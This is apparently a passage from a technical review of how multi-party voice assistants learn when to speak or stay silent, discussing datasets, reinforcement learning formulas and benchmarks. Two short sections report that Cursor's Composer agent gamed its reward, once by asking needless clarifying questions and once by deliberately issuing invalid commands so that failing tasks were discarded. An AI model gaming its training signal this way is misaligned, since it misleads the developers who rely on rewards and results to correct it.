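To get conversations that included an assistant, Nama and colleagues used language models to write them. They started with 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers. For each question, one model generated a social setting and selected a reason for the assistant to intervene, such as correcting a fact. Another model then wrote a discussion among two to six people in which an assistant spoke one to three times. The resulting dataset has 216,799 examples, each with up to eight messages of context and a label of "speak" or "silent".

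In 86% of the cases in *When2Speak* where the assistant spoke, nobody had addressed it. Training on it therefore mostly teaches a model when to volunteer something, and only occasionally how to recognise that somebody is talking to it. Nama and colleagues describe this share as realistic, but they had told the model that wrote the conversations not to let people address the assistant unless a follow-up required it. The figure reflects that instruction, so it can't be used to estimate how often real people want unrequested help.

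They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these examples and then trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward or penalty for each. About 87% of the test turns called for silence. The table converts the published error rates into counts per 1,000 turns, 130 of which call for a remark.

| Outcome in 1,000 turns | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
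|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke when it should | 113 | 62 | 106 |
| Missed a chance to speak | 17 | 68 | 24 |
| Interrupted when it shouldn't | 636 | 38 | 197 |

Fine-tuning nearly stopped the interruptions, but the model then missed half its chances to help. A much larger 70-billion-parameter model still missed 49%. Reinforcement learning recovered most of these chances but added more than three interruptions for each chance recovered. This is worthwhile only if a missed chance does more than three times as much harm as an interruption. The false-interruption rate was about 23%, more than twice the researchers' 10% target.

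The researchers had tried to control the balance between speaking and staying silent with a penalty for interrupting. Quadrupling the penalty made no consistent difference, and the false-interruption rate was between 19.5% and 22.7% at all three settings. They blame this partly on the training batches, in which half the turns called for speaking. A turn that was equally likely to call for speech or silence in that mix would have only a 13% chance of calling for speech in the test.

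There is another likely reason in the training formula. The method samples eight answers for each turn, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group. When silence is correct, there are only two possible rewards, one for speaking and one for staying silent. Let d be the gap between them and q the share of the eight answers that spoke. The training signal for speaking is then:

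−d(1 − q) / (d√(q(1 − q))) = −√((1 − q)/q)

The division cancels out the gap, so a larger penalty produces the same signal. A developer who wants interruptions to count for more would have to leave out the division or include more silent turns in the training batches. Nama and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of changing the trained model's confidence threshold for speaking, but they haven't yet tested it.

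### Giving the assistant a role

The right moment to speak also depends on what people want the assistant for. In *Adaptive Turn-Taking for Real-time Multi-Party Voice Agents*, Mitra, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model, ModeratorLM, to follow a written description of its role. The model receives sound in pieces of half a second to three seconds, along with a transcript, and after each piece it either takes a turn or produces nothing. They trained it mainly on about 75,000 synthetic spoken conversations covering 125 roles.

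Whether the model should speak or wait depends on its role. In one example, the model played two versions of a news anchor who had heard the same two opening remarks. It prepared to give the discussion some structure when the anchor was described as authoritative and fond of moderating panels, but waited when the anchor was described as composed and non-intrusive.

The researchers tested the model on real meetings by treating one participant as the assistant and writing a role description for that person. A version trained on the same conversations without roles took 33% of the turns that the person had taken, and 58% of the turns it took were right. With roles, these figures rose to 51% and 77%. When the model also reasoned about the conversation before deciding whether to speak, they rose to 74% and 81%, and the share of moments when it missed somebody addressing the assistant directly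 fell from 8% to 2%.

These labels again record when a person spoke. If the researchers based the role description on how that person behaved in the meeting, it may also have contained clues about how often they would talk. The model depended heavily on the transcript. In synthetic conversations, the version without reasoning took 57% of its turns with a transcript but 14% with sound alone.

A family could give the assistant a plainer role, such as "answer when we ask, and otherwise speak only if somebody is in danger". This would give developers a standard to train and test against, instead of a general idea of good conversation. It wouldn't settle what the assistant should do when Ruth wants it to be talkative and Karim wants it to be quiet.

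### Making costly mistakes count for more

These datasets treat all unwanted remarks alike, and none of them distinguishes a needless comment from a needless purchase. One way to include the difference is to weight each training error by the harm it would do. Let y be 1 if the person wanted an action and 0 if not, and let q be the model's output. Using B for the benefit of a wanted action and C for the harm of an unwanted one, the penalty for each training example is:

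−B × y × log(q) − C × (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

If the true probability that the person wants the action is p, the output that minimises the average penalty is:

q = pB / (pB + (1 − p)C)

The value of q is above 0.5 exactly when p is above the action threshold, C / (C + B). With the example utilities from earlier and p at 0.27, q would be 0.60 for the light and 0.02 for the coffee, so the model would learn to turn on the light and leave the coffee alone.

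The drawback is that q is no longer the probability that the person wants the action. If the family changed its mind about how bad an unwanted purchase is, the developer would have to retrain the model. It is usually better to train the model to estimate p accurately, and afterwards weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be. Fu and colleagues keep these steps separate so that developers can adjust how readily the assistant intervenes.

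Tests of weighted training have been discouraging. Fu and colleagues gave a trained model a second round of training, in which a reward score determined how much each example counted. Its F1 score was 81%, compared with 87% for the model trained only on 1,800 carefully selected examples. They attribute the lower score to unreliable probabilities in the reward score. Patel and colleagues tried a standard method for handling rare "speak" examples, and it didn't help either. Neither experiment weighted mistakes by their consequences for a household, so that idea remains a proposal.

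### Rewarding a question

An assistant also needs to learn when to ask, and a careless reward can teach it to ask too much. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how this happened to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which learns from how users respond to it. Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

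A kitchen assistant that lost points for wrong purchases but not for needless questions could similarly learn to ask about every mention of coffee. The reward should therefore include the cost of the question. For the message to Karim's mother, the earlier utilities would give:

| Response | Ruth wants it sent | Ruth doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | +5 | −20 |
| Ask first | +4 | −1 |
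| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

This table is a proposal, but two related methods are further along. Alibaba's simulated tasks treat a clarifying question as one step in a task and score what the assistant eventually does, so the assistant gets no credit for asking alone. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a household robot's software estimates how useful a question would be before asking it, by simulating how users with different preferences would answer and calculating how much each answer would improve its plan. A developer could use such estimates to label training examples, but both methods assume the person is already interacting with the assistant.

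### Learning from what people do next

People's reactions provide training examples that nobody has to label by hand. They are hard to interpret, though, because the same reaction can have several causes.

| Ruth's reaction | What the assistant might conclude | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" or "I didn't ask you" | It answered a remark meant for somebody else | She did ask, but the answer was too long |
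| Repeats her request | It wrongly ignored her | It responded but misheard her |
| Says "no, decaf" | It misunderstood the order | She is answering Karim |
| Says nothing | She is satisfied | She didn't notice, or has left the room |

Saraswat and colleagues built a system that uses such reactions without retraining the underlying model. When a reaction suggests a mistake, the system stores a general description of the conditions, such as the background noise and how fast the person was speaking. It adds these descriptions to the model's instructions the next time the model judges whether an activation was intended.

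The researchers tested the system on activations of a commercial assistant. When the model had to be at least 90% confident to block an activation, the stored descriptions raised the share of unintended activations it caught from 25% to 41%. Among genuine requests with noise or other problems, the share it wrongly blocked fell from 10.9% to 6.5%. But when the threshold was 85%, the model caught fewer unintended activations with the descriptions than without them, 43% instead of 55%.

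The descriptions also corrected 54% of a separate set of 180 mistakes by the original model. Because the set contained only mistakes, the test couldn't show whether the descriptions caused new ones. The same people may have appeared in both the training and test data. Most importantly, the researchers used human labels to find the mistakes the system learned from, and didn't check how accurately people's reactions would have identified them. The test supports storing patterns of error, but it doesn't show that an assistant can find its own mistakes without human labels.

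Cursor has better evidence that users' reactions can improve a product. In a live comparison, training Composer on them reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. But everyone who types to Composer is addressing it, so Cursor never has to work out whether a reaction was meant for somebody else. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) reports that people repeated or rephrased themselves in about 15% of the spoken interactions analysed. The researchers used this to improve speech recognition, not to detect who was being addressed.

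### Why reactions give a distorted picture

People stop correcting a device that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the light comes on by mistake 50 times a month. Ruth says "off" 40 times in January, but only 10 times in June. A company that measures mistakes by counting corrections would see a 75% improvement, although the light still comes on by mistake just as often. If the company also treats silence as approval, it will count the other 40 mistakes in June as examples of good behaviour.

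Missed requests distort the data in the opposite direction, because they leave less evidence than unwanted answers do. A company that trained only on complaints would make its assistant quieter, whether or not people wanted that.

Because Fu and colleagues can observe a person's reaction only when the assistant offers help, they give more weight to reactions in the kinds of cases where it rarely does. If the assistant offers help in one of every ten similar cases, each reaction counts ten times. This weighting can't correct for cases in which the assistant never acts. To learn about those, the assistant would occasionally have to act when it expected to be wrong, which might be acceptable for turning on a lamp but not for making a purchase.

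Composer exploited another gap in the records. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A developer who discards recordings with unclear speech when training a voice assistant might similarly remove many of the requests the assistant handles worst.

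If a company rewards engagement by giving its assistant a point for every exchange that continues and nothing for silence, speaking can never score worse than staying silent, so training will push the assistant to speak whenever it can. Rewarding accepted suggestions only partly fixes this, because people also accept badly timed ones.

A company could reduce these distortions by choosing a few moments at random and asking the family about them later in the app, instead of waiting for complaints. The sample would have to include moments when the assistant stayed silent, so the assistant would need to keep some record of speech it had decided to ignore.

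### Learning from recordings made by mistake

The most realistic examples of unintended activations are recordings of people who didn't mean to be recorded. Saraswat and colleagues' design limits this privacy problem by keeping no audio or word-for-word transcripts and storing its descriptions on the device. But to test it, they needed people to label the unintended activations. The researchers removed identifying details, and the users had agreed to the use of their data for product improvement, but a visitor whose voice was in the background may not have.

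In *Knowledge Transfer for Efficient On-device False Trigger Mitigation*, Dighe, Marchi and colleagues at Apple (2020) call even automatic transcription of a false activation "strongly undesirable" for privacy reasons. They built a small detector that runs on the device and judges the sound directly. It rejected 87% of false activations while accepting 99% of genuine requests, and in live use it rejected a false activation after hearing only 1.69 seconds of it. The detector reduces what an assistant takes in once it is in use, but the developer still needs examples of false activations to train it.

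Volunteers can supply some of the training examples, as in Apple's recordings of people solving crosswords together, and language models can write others. Neither source fully captures what happens in a home where people have forgotten about the microphone. After Ruth cancels a mistaken order, an assistant could ask her whether the company may use the recording. She could agree for herself, but if the recording includes the neighbour talking about her divorce, the company would need the neighbour's permission too.

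## Measuring whether assistants respond at the right moments

A test that counts only how often an assistant replies to requests will rank the most talkative system first, because an assistant that talks all the time never misses a request. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 therefore also count the moments when the assistant should have kept quiet. Counting only interruptions would favor an assistant that never talks.

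### Five kinds of remark

*Duplex-MPE*, from September 2026, tests full-duplex models in conversations among three or four people who share a room with an assistant called Aria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 scenes, such as classmates choosing somewhere to eat, and a speech synthesiser read them out. Each scene lasts about 100 seconds. The model under test hears half a minute of spoken instructions on when to answer, and then the conversation. It gets no transcript or speaker labels.

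The scenes contain five kinds of remark. In Ruth's kitchen they might sound like this:

| Kind of remark | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the assistant | "Alexa, which coffee is cheapest?" | Answer |
| Talk about the assistant | "Alexa bought the wrong coffee last time." | Stay silent |
| Remark to a person or another device | "Karim, which coffee is cheapest?" | Stay silent |
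| Remark to nobody | "Now where did I put the coffee?" | Stay silent |
| Request that a person then settles | "Alexa, are we out of coffee? Oh, never mind, here it is." | Answer, then stop |

The researchers report four separate scores: how often the model starts a reply within five seconds of a request, how often its answer is right, how often it stays silent when it should (a brief "got it" is allowed), and how often it stops within two seconds once a person has settled the question. The table shows five of the eight systems, in scenes where the request names Aria. Its first column also counts speech that was already under way when the request ended, so it is not one of the four scores.

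| System | Speaking after a request | Started a new reply | Answer correct | Stayed silent | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 99.0% | 75.6% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.5% | 94.8% | 45.3% | 92.7% | 56.3% |
| FLM-Audio | 95.1% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 0.8% |
| Voila | 80.5% | 80.2% | 1.2% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Freeze-Omni | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% | 82.5% | 6.5% |

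PersonaPlex leads the first column because it was nearly always talking. It stayed silent in only 840 of the 20,360 stretches that called for silence, or about 4%, compared with about 93% for MiniCPM-o. Freeze-Omni's 82.5% for silence is less impressive than it looks because the model started a reply to only 29 of 2,000 requests. The last column is harder to compare because it covers only the cases where a model began its answer after the question and was still talking when the person settled it. There were 1,661 such cases for MiniCPM-o and 76 for PersonaPlex.

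Even 93% would be hard to live with. MiniCPM-o spoke out of turn in about 1,500 stretches over 55 hours of conversation, or roughly 27 times an hour. The worst smart speakers in the television experiments activated wrongly about 0.4 times an hour. Only the speakers had a wake word to wait for, so the comparison is weak evidence of which has the better detector. But it gives a sense of the difference a family would notice if a maker dropped the wake word and used a model like this one.

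### With and without the name

Each scene in *Duplex-MPE* has a second version in which the request doesn't name Aria. In the scene about where to eat, the speaker instead asks whoever has "been logging all three numbers" which place is cheapest. Reviewers checked 50 of these requests and agreed that all were meant for Aria.

For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with the speakers labelled. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria, but only 30.4% of those that didn't. A second run produced almost the same gap. The instructions told the model to respond only when somebody spoke directly to Aria, and it may have applied this strictly. Other differences in wording may also explain some of the drop, since 339 of the 2,000 pairs differed outside the request as well. A model that behaved like this would do badly in a follow-up window, where people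 are supposed to leave the name out.

None of the eight speech models showed a gap of this kind. Their response rates changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the differences could be chance. A model that speaks regardless of who is being addressed would also show no gap, so this result does not show that the speech models work out the addressee from context better than Gemini does. PersonaPlex, for example, was speaking after 99% of requests with or without the name, and it also spoke during about 95% of the requests people made to each other or to another device.

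MiniCPM-o is more likely to understand when it is being addressed. It spoke after 95.5% of the named requests and 94.3% of the unnamed ones, but intruded on only about 4% of requests meant for somebody else. However, a model could get similar results without understanding any speech, by speaking after every one-second pause. The test leaves up to five seconds of silence after a request to Aria, but the next person starts talking half a second after a remark to somebody else. A model following this rule would therefore answer every request and interrupt nobody. Putting longer pauses after some of the remarks to other people would help to show whether MiniCPM-o does more than detect pauses.

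There is some independent evidence that MiniCPM-o 4.5 often stays silent correctly but for the wrong reason. *CoDeTT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models what to do at a given moment in a conversation and which of fourteen situations explained their choice. In English conversations, when MiniCPM-o 4.5 correctly decided not to reply, it picked the wrong situation 35% to 52% of the time, depending on how much of the earlier conversation it had. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure was about 19%. Some of these mistakes are harmless, because "the user is talking to someone else" and "the speaker isn't addressing the system" mean nearly the same thing. The reason a model picks from a list may also have little to do with how it reached its decision. But a model that stays quiet because it mistakes a user's remark for background noise will probably also stay quiet when the user is talking to it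 from across the room.

### A game in which the voice decides

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can use the speaker's identity to decide whether to talk. Three synthetic voices explain a game and then play it with the assistant. Each of the two teams has a leader and a follower, and whenever one leader speaks, the other team's follower has to reply. If the assistant is the follower on Karim's team and Ruth leads the other team, it has to answer Ruth and stay silent after Karim. The replies are easy, such as any word or the next number up.

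The assistant should speak in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The twelve voice agents, including GPT-Realtime and Gemini 3.1 Live, scored between 46% and 53%. In a different task, where somebody named the assistant and asked who had won an argument, eight of the twelve replied at least 99% of the time. Replying was always right in that task, so it couldn't reveal that the agents were poor at judging when to speak.

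The researchers also gave the game to Gemini 3.1 Pro in writing. It scored 49.2% with only the words and 98.4% when each line had a label such as "Speaker 1". The model could therefore follow the rules, but it needed to be told who had said what.

This contrast is partly a result of how the team selected conversations. They kept only those in which a language model could identify the speakers with such labels but not without them. The filter didn't guarantee the agents' poor results, though. They heard the voices, which the researchers had chosen to be easy to tell apart, yet did no better than a model with a bare transcript. In a version with only one human voice, GPT-Realtime reached 76% and Gemini 2.5 Live 68%, so those two could follow the rules at least some of the time.

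One result suggests that telling voices apart isn't the only difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepts audio, though not in real time. When asked afterwards who had said something, it named the right speaker 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but it scored only 53% in the game. It could often identify the speaker when asked, but didn't use this to decide whether it was its turn.

Shih and colleagues also warned five of the real-time agents that several people might be speaking, but the agents' scores in the game stayed between 47% and 52%. In the argument task, the warning raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Live's suitable replies from 37% to 85%. A developer still can't rely on one added sentence to make an assistant distinguish Edie's "yes, order it" from her mother's.

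### How well people do

Assistants may not be able to score perfectly, because people also disagree about whom a remark is for. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026), twelve people watched recordings of two design meetings. The video stopped after each of 347 remarks, and the viewers said whether the remark was for one of the four participants, the group or nobody in particular. Their answers matched the official labels 66.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the sound, the video and a transcript, matched them 61.4% of the time. Answering "the group" every time would have scored 28.4%.

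Two-thirds is probably too low an estimate of human ability, because the twelve people were not native English speakers and watched from a fixed camera instead of sitting at the table. But the labels are not fully reliable either. The trained annotators who produced them agreed only moderately, even with access to the whole conversation, scoring roughly 0.45 to 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human judges in *Speak or Stay Silent* did about as badly on a harder question, whether a person should speak at all.

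A kitchen assistant has an easier task in one respect. It only needs to know whether the remark was meant for it, and Ruth could answer that if asked. A test that uses outside labellers should at least report results separately for the remarks they disagree about. Otherwise a model could lose points on cases with no clearly right answer.

In the same study, Gemini gained little from the recordings. It scored 61.4% with the earlier conversation, sound and video, 61.1% without the sound, and 59.6% without sound or video. Removing the earlier conversation instead lowered the score to 38.3%. When the researchers added written notes of where the speaker was looking to the full input, the score rose to 64.1%, although the model already had the video. That gain is small enough to be chance. If it is real, Gemini could use gaze when it was described in writing but was poor at detecting it in video.

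### Side talk

In one test with human voices, extra microphones made AI glasses much better at telling requests from remarks they should ignore. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded people wearing the glasses in offices, cars, parks and streets as they acted out short conversations from loose scripts. One task contained 582 remarks that the glasses should ignore and 500 requests. A speech model using one channel of sound handled 85.6% of them correctly, and a similar model using several microphones handled 93.9%. Several microphones let a device detect the direction a voice comes from, which helps most with glasses because the wearer's mouth is always in the same place relative to the microphones. A smart speaker on a kitchen shelf could detect where someone was standing, but not whom they were talking to.

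An assistant may also have to ignore side talk while it is speaking. If it is reading out a recipe and Ruth tells Edie that dinner is nearly ready, it should carry on. If Ruth says "wait, how much salt?", it should stop and answer. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) played synthetic remarks of both kinds, as well as unrelated background voices, to five systems while the systems were speaking. The table shows how often each system answered.

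| System | Interruption (should answer) | Remark to somebody else (shouldn't) | Background voice (shouldn't) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Live | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 10% | 1% |

GPT-4o Realtime handled interruptions best, but it also answered nearly everything else. Amazon's Nova Sonic ignored almost all background voices and kept talking through 71% of genuine interruptions. Although Gemini answered none of the remarks made to somebody else, it answered 70% of the background voices and responded to only a third of the attempts to interrupt it. The researchers had made the remarks to other people quieter and slightly muffled, as if the speaker had turned away, so a system could have ignored them because of their volume.

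### Where the newest models stand

These systems are old by the standards of December 2026. The version of GPT-4o Realtime in the table dates from December 2024. A search found no published results on tests like these for GPT‑Live, gpt-realtime-2 or Gemini 3.8 Live, although their makers advertise or recommend ways for them to stay silent. Alibaba's latest speech model answers far fewer remarks meant for other people than its predecessor did, which is good reason to expect progress.

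*People Making Conversation* (October 2026) covers somewhat newer products, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice. In these services, a separate detector on the company's servers decides when the user has finished. The test ran GPT Realtime with the detector set to 300 milliseconds of silence and then 500. These settings also matter when testing whether an assistant can tell who is being addressed. If it answers when Ruth pauses while talking to Karim, the detector's timer may be at fault rather than the model. For this reason, *Duplex-MPE* left out systems that don't listen continuously, since its testers would have had to choose when to call on the model.

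To test these products fairly, evaluators should therefore report the pause settings and use the maker's recommended set-up. For gpt-realtime-2, that set-up includes the tool that lets the model end a turn without replying. A separate test without the tool would also be useful, because it would show how a careless developer's product behaves.

### What short scenes leave out

Most of these conversations are tidier than real ones. *Duplex-MPE* uses the same four synthetic voices throughout. *MP-Bench* has no overlapping speech, whereas 24.5% of the speech in the real meetings it uses for comparison overlaps. *MP-Bench* argues that agents that fail on clean sound would do no better on messy sound. That is reasonable, but a high score on clean sound wouldn't show that an assistant would work well in a real kitchen.

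Accuracy can also depend on the style of conversation. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 systems on 30 hours of talk between pairs of voice actors, in six styles ranging from arguments to storytelling. The systems recognised the end of a turn about equally well in every style, but they mistook sounds like "mm-hm" for interruptions most often in casual chat, where such sounds are common. An assistant that does well in a design meeting may therefore do worse in casual chat over dinner.

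Requests are also unusually common in *Duplex-MPE*. About 15% of its remarks call for an answer from the assistant, compared with the 2% assumed for a home in the earlier base-rate example. At 2%, a model with MiniCPM-o's scores would answer about 19 requests and intrude about 72 times for every 1,000 remarks, so only about one in five of its responses would be wanted.

A home assistant has to keep working for days, but each scene restarts the model and ends after a couple of minutes, so a slow decline would hardly show. Even so, two models showed signs of decline. Voila was speaking after 85.5% of the earliest named requests and 76.4% of the latest, and MiniCPM-o's answers became less accurate later in the scenes.

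Mistakes in these tests have no further consequences, such as a charge to the user's account, so a needless "got it, ordering coffee" is scored the same as any other needless sentence. An assistant also gets little or no credit for checking whether it was addressed. The judge in *Duplex-MPE* counts a new question as an intrusion, so "Was that for me?" fails in the same way as a confident wrong answer. In the game, any word counts as taking a turn. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* is partly an exception because it accepts a brief check when a remark was meant for somebody else, though the five systems almost never made one.

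### A week in forty homes

A fuller test would use days of sound from real households. Researchers could recruit forty families and give each a prototype that listens without a wake word. The prototype would control real lamps but only simulate sending messages or buying things, and a phone would show what it would have done. Each person would carry a silent button and press it whenever they spoke to the assistant. Every evening, the researchers would ask the families about a random sample of other moments, to find requests made without a button press.

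The button would finally make it possible to count missed requests. It would also be a nuisance, and people who have to think about whom they are addressing may start to speak more clearly than usual. Comparing the first day with the last would give some idea of the size of this effect.

The same recordings could then go to every assistant in the comparison. Replaying them is fair, since all the systems hear the same thing, but a recorded family can't object, repeat a request or give up. The best few systems would therefore need a live trial too. The researchers should report at least the following:

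| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| False activations | Number per hour, counted separately for recording, speaking and acting |
| Missed requests | Share of all requests, including those that left no trace on the device |
| Calibration | Whether the assistant's probabilities match what people meant, in follow-up windows and at other times |
| Questions | How many were needless, and how many prevented a mistake |
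| Harm | Errors of each type multiplied by their cost, for each type of action |
| Accent and age | Both error rates for each group, with the same settings for everyone |
| Effect on the family | How freely people talk with the device on and off |

Some speech models don't output a probability, so the testers couldn't check their calibration directly. They could play the same moment twenty times and count how often the model speaks, but a model that speaks every time isn't necessarily certain. It would be better if developers supplied the probability.

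Forty families for a week, at twelve waking hours a day, would give 3,360 hours. That is enough for common errors but only just enough for rare ones. If unwanted purchases happen at a rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A test of 3,360 hours without a single unwanted purchase would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once in 1,100 hours. For one family, that is about once in three months. A maker who wanted to promise less than one a year would need to record four times as much.

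Results by accent and age need planning for the same reason. If older people with a regional accent make 200 requests in the test and the assistant misses 5% of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The real uncertainty is larger because requests from the same person resemble each other. The researchers would have to seek out families with young children, grandparents and people who speak English as a second language, since a general sample may not contain enough of them. They should also use the same detection threshold for every group. A detector that is stricter with one accent might miss more of those speakers' requests while appearing to do well on false activations.

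The recordings would be extremely private. Visitors would have to agree before anyone kept their words, and families should be able to delete any hour without giving a reason. These deletions would remove some of the most awkward moments, which may be the ones where an unwanted response does the most harm. The labels should stay secret so that developers can't train on them. Jiang and colleagues already keep the labels secret for 116 of their 154 conversations.

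### Two systems that swap places

Weighting errors by how serious they are can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that in one week a family asks for the light 100 times, for a message 20 times and for coffee 10 times. System A responds readily and System B is more cautious. The table uses the same illustrative figures for each error as before, counting a missed request as the benefit lost.

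| Error | Cost of each | System A: errors | System A: cost | System B: errors | System B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed request for the light | 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 60 |
| Missed request for a message | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Missed request for coffee | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Unwanted light | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Unwanted message | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwanted coffee order | 50 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
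| Total | | 19 | 171 | 34 | 101 |

System B is better than System A when errors are weighted by harm, even though B makes 34 errors and A makes 19. Four of A's errors are unwanted messages and orders, which together do more harm than all of B's errors.

The result depends on the guess that an unwanted order should count for 50. If it counted for less than 15, perhaps because the shop readily takes coffee back, A would be ahead again. Testers should therefore publish the number of errors of each type, so that other people can apply their own weights. The result also depends on just two coffee orders. If A had made none that week, its total would have been 71 and it would have won, which is another reason to test for a long time.

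Now suppose System A asks before it sends a message or buys anything, with a penalty of 1 per question. If people always answer and it always hears them correctly, the four unwanted actions become four needless questions. It also has to ask about the 19 messages and 10 orders that people did want. Its total penalty falls from 171 to 64, well below System B's. But a test that counts each needless question as an error would still give System A 19 errors.
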